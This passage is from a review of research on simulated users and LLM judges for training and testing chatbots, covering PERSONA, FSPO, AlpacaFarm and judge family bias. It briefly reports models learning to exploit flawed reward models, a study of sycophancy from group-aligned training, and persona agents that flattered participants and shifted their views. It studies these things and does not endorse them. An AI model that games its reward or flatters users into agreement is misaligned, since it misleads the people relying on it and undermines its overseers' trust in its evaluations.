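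*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. Training on the average makes the model direct with everyone. A user in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that doesn't match their preferences on any of the three. The paper also cites earlier research in which models predicted the majority's preferences well but the minority's badly.

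*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* argues that a score based on pooled comparisons depends on who supplied the labels and how the developer combined them, so it does not reveal a neutral "human preference." Combining the labels amounts to applying a voting rule that nobody chose openly. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) adds that a choice between two answers hides much of the variety in people's views, even when the data record who made it, and recommends also collecting ratings and other kinds of feedback.

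### How a personalised model could learn stereotypes

One remedy is to train a model that adapts to each user, as a mixed logit model allows tastes to vary. But if the simulated feedback exaggerates group differences, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with income in the laptop survey, the personalised model will give too much weight to a user's group and too little to what the user does.

Suppose 55% of older people prefer long answers, but the figure is 95.6% in simulated labels. An older user who prefers short answers starts picking them. Assume each such pick is four times as likely from someone who prefers short answers as from someone who prefers long ones.

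| Short answers picked so far | Estimated chance that the user prefers long answers, starting from 55% | The same, starting from 95.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 96% |
| 1 | 23% | 84% |
| 2 | 7% | 58% |
| 3 | 2% | 25% |

A model that had learned the figure from human respondents would switch to short answers after one pick, while the other model would keep writing long answers until the third pick.

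Training data built from real surveys can also exaggerate the differences between groups. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained models to match 13 demographic groups, using each group's most common survey answer as the chosen reply and any other answer as the rejected one. It left out questions on which all the groups had the same most common answer. If 51% of one group and 49% of another agree with a statement and the rest disagree, every training example on that question teaches the first group's model to agree and the second's to disagree. The study tests whether this training also makes models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

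### Simulated users in training, real people in the test

The most favourable result for simulated preferences comes from Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) in *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation). They generated more than a million simulated preferences, trained a small model on them and tested it on real people. Their main data set covers everyday questions, such as how to learn to cook, and they built it in five steps.

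1. A language model writes 30 personas for each combination of age, region and gender, 1,500 in total.
2. GPT-4o writes the questions. Some could come from anyone, while others concern a particular trait, such as an older person's question about retirement.
3. Several models write the answers. To get variety, the researchers first have a model list different viewpoints and then answer from each one, for instance recommending a cooking video, a recipe book or a class.
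4. A model such as GPT-4o chooses between two answers on the persona's behalf. If the description does not settle the choice, the model picks at random and adds a detail to the persona that would lead to the same choice next time.
5. The model labels the pairs again using the completed personas. The researchers discard pairs where the label depends on the order of the answers.

The added details made GPT-4o's labels much more consistent. When it labelled the same pair repeatedly, the entropy of its choices (a measure of unpredictability) fell from 0.64 to 0.13, equivalent to going from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. Real people are far less consistent, but Singh and colleagues wanted clear patterns that a model could learn.

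They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to predict a user's next choice from a few earlier ones. In an extended version, the model writes a description of the user before answering the question. A language model judged the answers on behalf of simulated users who were not seen in training. The table shows how often it preferred each version's answers to those of Llama without this training.

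| Version | Win rate with simulated users |
|---|---|
| Untrained Llama with the user's earlier choices in the prompt | 63.2% |
| Trained on the preferences without personalisation | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description of the user | 90.3% |
| Untrained Llama given the true persona | 90.9% |

FSPO also did well on two other tasks with simulated users, writing reviews to a user's taste and adjusting explanations to a user's education.

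For the human test, the researchers recruited 50 people, evenly split across genders and continents. Each person first chose between answers to nine questions, to give the model examples of their preferences, and then compared a personalised answer with a baseline answer for each of 11 new questions. FSPO won 68.2% of the comparisons with the untrained Llama and 72.3% of those with a model trained to imitate the preferred answers in the simulated data.

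The advantage over the untrained model was smaller with real people than with simulated users, but still large. It is unclear how much of it came from personalisation. With simulated users, a model trained without personalisation already won 72.4% of comparisons, but the human test did not include that model. The human test also left out a model trained on human feedback because, according to Singh and colleagues, no suitable public data set exists. FSPO therefore shows that training on simulated preferences can produce answers that real people like better, but not that simulated preferences are as good as human ones.

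The test conditions were also favourable. The researchers matched the length, format and number of viewpoints of the competing answers. They used only questions like those people ask when they want a recommendation, and left out questions about values, where exaggerating a group's opinions could do more damage. In a separate test on PRISM, a preference dataset that includes political questions, FSPO predicted 82.8% of new choices, compared with 61.7% for training without personalisation. This result supports the training method more than the simulated data, because the preferences in PRISM came from real people.

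Singh and colleagues do address the worry about stereotypes. They argue that because the model picks at random whenever a persona's description is insufficient to decide, a persona can end up with any combination of preferences, including ones the model would not have guessed. Listing several viewpoints for each question also widens the range of answers.

The argument is convincing for choices that the description doesn't cover, but the random pick applies only when the model classifies the description as insufficient. If the model treats "a 70-year-old woman" as enough to settle a choice about technology, the label will reflect the stereotype. Singh and colleagues suggest that a cooking video suits younger, more tech-savvy people and that a recipe book or a class may suit older ones. They did not test whether the trained model gives older people such answers more often than older people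 want them. One could directly test a version that also receives demographic facts by giving it one person's choices and another person's age, as Wang, Shan and Ku did with survey profiles.

### Experiments that compare human and simulated feedback

*AlpacaFarm* provides the clearest early evidence that simulated labels can mislead developers. GPT-4 matched the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), but its labels varied much less (0.10 on the study's measure of variability, compared with 0.35 for people). When the researchers trained models on human labels, pushing the reward higher eventually made the answers worse. This decline did not appear when GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the evaluation, so a developer would have concluded that much longer training was safe. The decline returned when the researchers used 13 simulated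 annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels. The models tested are now very old, but the results show that simulated labels can agree with people as often as another person does and still be a poor substitute for human labels in training.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, compared human and simulated labels more directly. They had Gemini 3 Flash label 155,577 pairs of responses that users had already compared on Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. Its labels matched the users' 68% of the time. They trained small reward models and tested how well these predicted people's choices on expert-level prompts. A model trained on 45,000 human labels did better than one trained on 110,000 simulated labels, and adding the simulated labels to the human ones did not help. Several of the researchers work for Arena, which collects human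 labels.

Despite this result, the reward models trained on simulated labels may have preferred the right answers, because the test used the loss defined earlier, which heavily penalises overconfidence. In the worked example, a reward model that had learned the human split would score 0.60 on people's choices, where lower is better, and one that predicted 50 to 50 every time would score 0.69. A model that had learned the overconfident simulated split would score 0.94, even though it would always favour the majority's answer.

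Simulated labels became useful when Driss and colleagues gave every training example its own weight. They adjusted the weights to improve predictions of 3,000 choices that people had made on expert-level prompts. Training on the weighted mixture of human and simulated labels then worked better than training on the human labels alone. Like the statistical corrections for surveys, this method uses a smaller set of human answers to decide how much to rely on the simulated ones.

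In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant through conversations with different simulated users, all based on the same language model. Some users were the ordinary model instructed to play a person, and one was fine-tuned on real people's messages to chatbots. Language models scored the conversations in every case, so the experiment isolates the effect of the user's behaviour.

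In a test with 283 people, the assistant trained with the ordinary role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no clear improvement, although its score with that simulated user had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. In this test, the training was wasted but did not make the assistant worse. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant. On a benchmark built from real conversations, adding personas to the role-playing user raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 55% to 61%, compared with 68% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. Using a larger and newer model for the role-playing user brought no significant further gain.

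### Harms that nobody has measured directly

These experiments measured average performance and did not report whether training on simulated labels serves people in the minority worse than training on human labels does. That harm is inferred from the arithmetic of the reward model and the narrow range of answers that simulated respondents give. It is plausible, but its size is unknown, particularly since training on human labels also suppresses minority views. Harm from stereotypes is also plausible but unmeasured, because the evidence that simulated respondents exaggerate group differences comes from surveys, not from models trained on their answers.

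The evidence on diversity is mostly theoretical. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) analyses a model that developers repeatedly retrain on a selection of its own outputs. If a single preference guides the selection, the model can gradually lose the ability to produce outputs which that preference doesn't favour. If the selection alternates between two preferences, the model settles into a stable mixture of the outputs each one favours. Simulated labels that always follow the majority would resemble the case with one preference.

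A direct test would need several human labels for each pair of answers. Researchers could train one reward model on the human labels and another on simulated labels for the same pairs, then report how well each predicts the choices of people who usually disagree with the majority.

Another option is to test simulated panels designed to preserve disagreement. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) generates many varied simulated respondents and weights them so that their combined answers match the shares in a real survey. On new questions from 14 American surveys, the average squared error was 0.014, which corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points in the share choosing an answer. The method needs real survey results to set the weights, and the study did not use the panel's answers to train a reward model.

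## Testing models with simulated users

Developers also use simulated preferences to test finished models. Testing a chatbot on many kinds of people means recruiting them again for every new version, whereas simulated users are always available and can score every version in the same way. But if those scores don't match what real people want, a developer who relies on them may choose the wrong version without noticing.

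### 1,586 invented Americans

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built a large test of this kind in *PERSONA*. They sampled records of real people from the US Census Bureau, so that combinations of age, income and occupation would be realistic, and used GPT-4 to remove inconsistent profiles. They then added personality scores, values and quirks, and had GPT-4 write the more open-ended parts. The resulting profiles include a 73-year-old retired manager who was born in the Philippines, votes Democrat and gardens, and a ten-year-old girl who likes to draw.

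The 3,868 questions came from PRISM, the collection of real people's conversations with chatbots, and the researchers used GPT-4 to keep those likely to divide opinion. They matched questions with personas at random so that a model could not guess a user's views from the topic. They then made each preference in three steps.

1. GPT-4 answers the question without seeing the persona.
2. GPT-4 sees the persona, criticises the answer from that person's point of view and rewrites it.
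3. The data set records the rewritten answer as the preferred one.

The data set has 200 such pairs for each of the 1,586 personas, or 317,200 in total. The researchers assumed the preference labels without first having a simulated user compare the two answers. When GPT-4 later chose on the personas' behalf, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time, but it had also written both answers.

Another problem is that the rewriting instructions described every person as someone who "prefers short answers" and required GPT-4 to make the new answer shorter than the old one. If GPT-4 followed them, a program that always picked the shorter answer would match nearly every label without reading the personas.

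Castricato and colleagues also checked the simulated choices against people. They recruited 80 participants and assigned four to each of 20 personas. Each participant answered ten questions as the persona would, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the models' choices. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

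For GPT-4, kappa was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which means 80% to 90% agreement if both options are equally popular. The paper is inconsistent about which models agreed best with people. But the participants were also guessing what the people described would choose. If they and GPT-4 share a stereotype of retired Filipino-American Democrats, they will agree whether or not the stereotype is true. Checking GPT-4 against real preferences would have required asking people who fit the descriptions to choose for themselves.

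Outsiders may disagree about what a persona wants. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), pairs of human judges agreed 94% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 40% on prompts adapted to a persona. Agreement between people and language models fell from 90% to 50%. The samples were small, and the personas had some technical preferences that the judges did not share or fully understand.

To score a new model, Castricato and colleagues have it answer questions for a persona, and a judge model decides whether each answer still needs revision to suit that persona. Models that did not see the persona scored about 5%, regardless of their size. A high score therefore shows that a model can use a written description as the judge expects, but not that people who fit the description would like the answers. The 5% score also suggests that the judge almost never accepts an ordinary answer. Real users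 are easier to please. In the human test of FSPO, they preferred the ordinary model's answer in 32% of comparisons.

### Users made from reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, wanted to avoid demographic descriptions, which they considered reductive. Their simulated users are mixtures of ten existing reward models. A user's score for an answer is

score = weight 1 × reward from model 1 + … + weight 10 × reward from model 10

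The weights are random, never negative, and add up to 1. Suppose only two reward models matter. One gives answers A and B rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, and the other gives them 0.5 and 2.5. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 scores A at 1.7 and B at 1.3, so prefers A. A user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 scores A at 0.95 and B at 2.05, so prefers B.

Each of the 10,402 prompts comes with eight answers from strong models of the time. Among 1,000 of these users, a majority preferred the same answer on only about half of the prompts. With persona prompts, the figure was close to 90%. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the researchers gave the persona prompts to a reward model, which is trained to score answers rather than play roles.

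The simulated users' answers to American opinion polls also matched the public's fairly well, scoring 0.839 out of 1. But ada, a small, very old OpenAI model, did almost as well for Black Americans, scoring 0.823 to the simulated users' 0.833. A population can apparently score well just by giving varied answers.

These users have no age, job, income or past, so they can't show whether a chatbot serves older people worse than younger ones. If all ten reward models score A above B, every possible user prefers A, because no mixture with positive weights can reverse a unanimous ranking. Real people with unusual tastes would therefore be missing. Zollo and colleagues say they do not claim to depict human behaviour faithfully. They compare their test to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that helped computer vision advance even though few people need software to tell 120 breeds of dog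 apart. This is a reasonable defence of a test for comparing personalisation methods, but good results on the test give a company no reason to expect that its customers will be satisfied.

### Simulated annotators for comparing training methods

*AlpacaFarm* had the narrower aim of using simulated annotators to find out which training methods would work best with human feedback, so that researchers could experiment cheaply before paying for human labels. It ranked the same methods and models using simulated and human feedback, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. The table shows how often annotators preferred each system's answers to those of text-davinci-003.

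| System | Simulated annotators | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 70% |
| ChatGPT | 61% | 53% |
| LLaMA 7B after reinforcement learning | 47% | 55% |
| LLaMA 7B before reinforcement learning | 37% | 44% |
| text-davinci-001 | 24% | 33% |

(In the third row, each column uses a model trained on that column's kind of feedback.) The order is nearly the same, but the win rates are off by 7 to 9 percentage points, and people put the trained LLaMA slightly ahead of ChatGPT. The human benchmark was also narrow, because the researchers hired only the 16 of 34 candidates whose labels matched the researchers' own more than 70% of the time.

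GPT-4's labels agreed well with people's, but training on them did not show the point at which further training makes answers worse. The researchers therefore switched to 13 simulated annotators, which used different models and prompts, and randomly flipped some labels. They attribute the decline to inconsistent labels, which produce a flawed reward model that a language model learns to exploit with enough training. GPT-4's labels were too consistent to cause this. The changes raised the variability of the training labels to 0.43, compared with 0.35 for human labels. Random flips alone also seemed to bring the decline back, though less strongly.

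They left the flips out when evaluating models, because random errors do not change a ranking. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a true win rate w becomes

0.75 × w + 0.25 × (1 − w) = 0.25 + 0.5 × w

so 60% becomes 55% and 70% becomes 60%, in the same order.

The more realistic simulated annotators produced labels that were less useful for training. A model trained on their labels won 43% of comparisons judged by people, no better than the 44% it won before that training. A model trained on GPT-4's more consistent labels won 50%, and one trained on human labels won 55%. A developer may therefore need one simulator to predict how training will go and another to label the training data.

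### The circularity argument

Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the answers, supply the preferences and judge the results. Critics call this kind of validation circular.

1. The test is supposed to estimate how real people would judge a model's answers.
2. Simulated users differ from people in systematic ways, for instance by favouring a certain style.
3. The tested model tends to produce what the simulated users wrongly favour, because both learned from similar text or one learned from the other's output.
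4. Shared errors therefore raise the score just as real quality does, and the score does not show which of the two raised it.
5. A high score is then weak evidence about people, and adding more simulated users of the same kind does not make it stronger.

A judge related to the model being tested can provide weaker evidence than an independent judge. Suppose people would like half of a model's answers. An independent judge approves 80% of the answers people like and 20% of those they dislike, so an answer it approves has an 80% chance of being one people like. A related judge approves 85% of the answers people like but also 60% of those they dislike, because it shares the model's errors. Its approval raises the chance from 50% to only 59% (85 ÷ (85 + 60)).

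Using several models as judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine on a labelling task with known answers and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The equivalent number of independent judges is

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

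The argument is weaker for ranking models that are all equally related to the judge. *AlpacaFarm* found that its annotators favoured answers from their own underlying model, so it gave every training method the same starting data. The third step is also an empirical claim, and its strength varies a good deal between models.

### How much judges favour their relatives

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour models that learned from them. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the large models judge these "students" against one another. The leakage score measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate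 and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = 20%.

The table shows the average scores for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
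| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was 5.2% when the students learned from the judges' choices between answers instead of from the judges' own answers. This training method is closer to how developers use simulated preferences, so the large figures in the table probably overstate the problem in that use. The bias was generally smaller on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, than on subjective questions, the kind used in preference tests.

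The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so they probably did not favour them deliberately. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero. Perhaps neither judge was biased towards its own students. But the score only compares the two judges with each other, so it would not reveal a style that both liked more than people do.

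In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured the effect without student models. Larger models from four open families each judged every other model's answers but not their own.

| Family of the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
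| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |

(Rounding explains the small mismatch in the first row.) Comparing different judges on the same family's answers removes the distortion caused by differences in answer quality. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, would put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, but only because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

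Family bias did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for human opinions of the answers, but it shrank by 61% when they adjusted for how predictable each judge found the text. This suggests that judges favour writing that resembles their own. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55% of cases, so answer order is a more basic problem than family bias in tests that show each pair only once.

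Other studies have mixed results on family bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their families by 3.8% and 2.6%, but a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), a DeepSeek judge was stricter than a Gemini judge by about the same amount whether or not the answers came from a DeepSeek model. Family bias is common but not universal, and it is often only a few percentage points, which is enough to reverse a close ranking but not to make a poor model look excellent.

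These studies mostly compare models with one another, so they miss errors that all the models share. Comparing simulated users with real people can reveal those errors. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, complained less when things went wrong and often rated the service more favourably. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulation overestimated the assistant's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. It was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a company that tested only on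 simulated customers would know least about how well it serves these speakers.

### Testing on real users' choices

The best answer to the circularity argument is to test models on choices that real users have already made. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) assembles such a test from 131 users of the Chatbot Arena website and 723 PRISM participants. A model receives some of a user's earlier choices and predicts which of two answers that user preferred in other comparisons.

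The paper's own method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model guess the reasons for a user's earlier choices and keep the guesses that help predict other choices by the same user. It then uses these guesses to write a description of the user and adds the most informative examples. The table shows the accuracy with Llama 3.3 70B. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
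|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographics only | not available | 53.9% |
| SynthesizeMe, examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| SynthesizeMe, description and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Reward model trained on choices from the same source, not personalised | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| The same reward model with descriptions | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The user's own choices helped this model, but demographics did not. Adding the written description did not improve on the examples alone. An ordinary reward model with no personalisation beat every prompted judge, much as a simple lookup table had matched or beaten language models on opinion surveys. Adding descriptions to the reward model made no clear difference. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) also found that imitating particular evaluators gave small gains over a plain judge, of 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

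Language models still helped select the data for this test. GPT-4o-mini picked questions that seemed suitable for personalisation, and the researchers kept only pairs on which five model judges disagreed strongly. This filter probably makes prompted judges look worse than they would on ordinary questions. But a real user made every choice that counts as correct, so a model can't raise its score by reproducing a simulator's mistakes about what people want.

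Recorded choices also cover only answers that people have already seen, which is the reason Castricato and colleagues gave for simulating users. They can test a reward model, which scores existing answers, but someone has to judge the new answers that a new chatbot writes. A developer could use recorded choices to check a simulated judge and then use that judge on new answers, as long as these are not too different from the recorded ones. Li and colleagues tried several corrections on comparisons with human labels. The best one used a separate set of examples to adjust for the judge's bias, and it cut their measure of that bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

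### People who help design their own agent

Asking people whether a simulation represents them seems to avoid the problem. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) tried this with 12 people in Britain. Each filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 used the answers to write a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description, compared their own answers to questions about home energy with those of an agent based on it, and revised the description if the answers differed too much.

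Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell then put new scenarios to the people and the agents separately. Some agents matched the direction of all their person's answers, while others matched almost none. People sometimes chose "neither", but the agents never did. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the person against. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents wrote about benefits to the electricity grid.

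The participants had not seen these results. They had mostly seen an agent answer well or improve after they corrected it. Some also moved towards the agent's view. One wanted cheaper energy for struggling households to depend on when they used it, partly so that people would not sit watching television all day. The agent pointed out that such households might find it hard to change their habits, and the participant decided that it had captured "everything that I would want". This validation is circular too, because the agent had influenced the person judging it.

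Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests that people value what they helped to make and readily accept flattering general descriptions as personal. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't help make their agents, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. Some of the disagreement may reflect how easily people's views on unfamiliar energy schemes change. But the agents' answers were much more alike than the people's, which no participant could have noticed because each saw only one agent.
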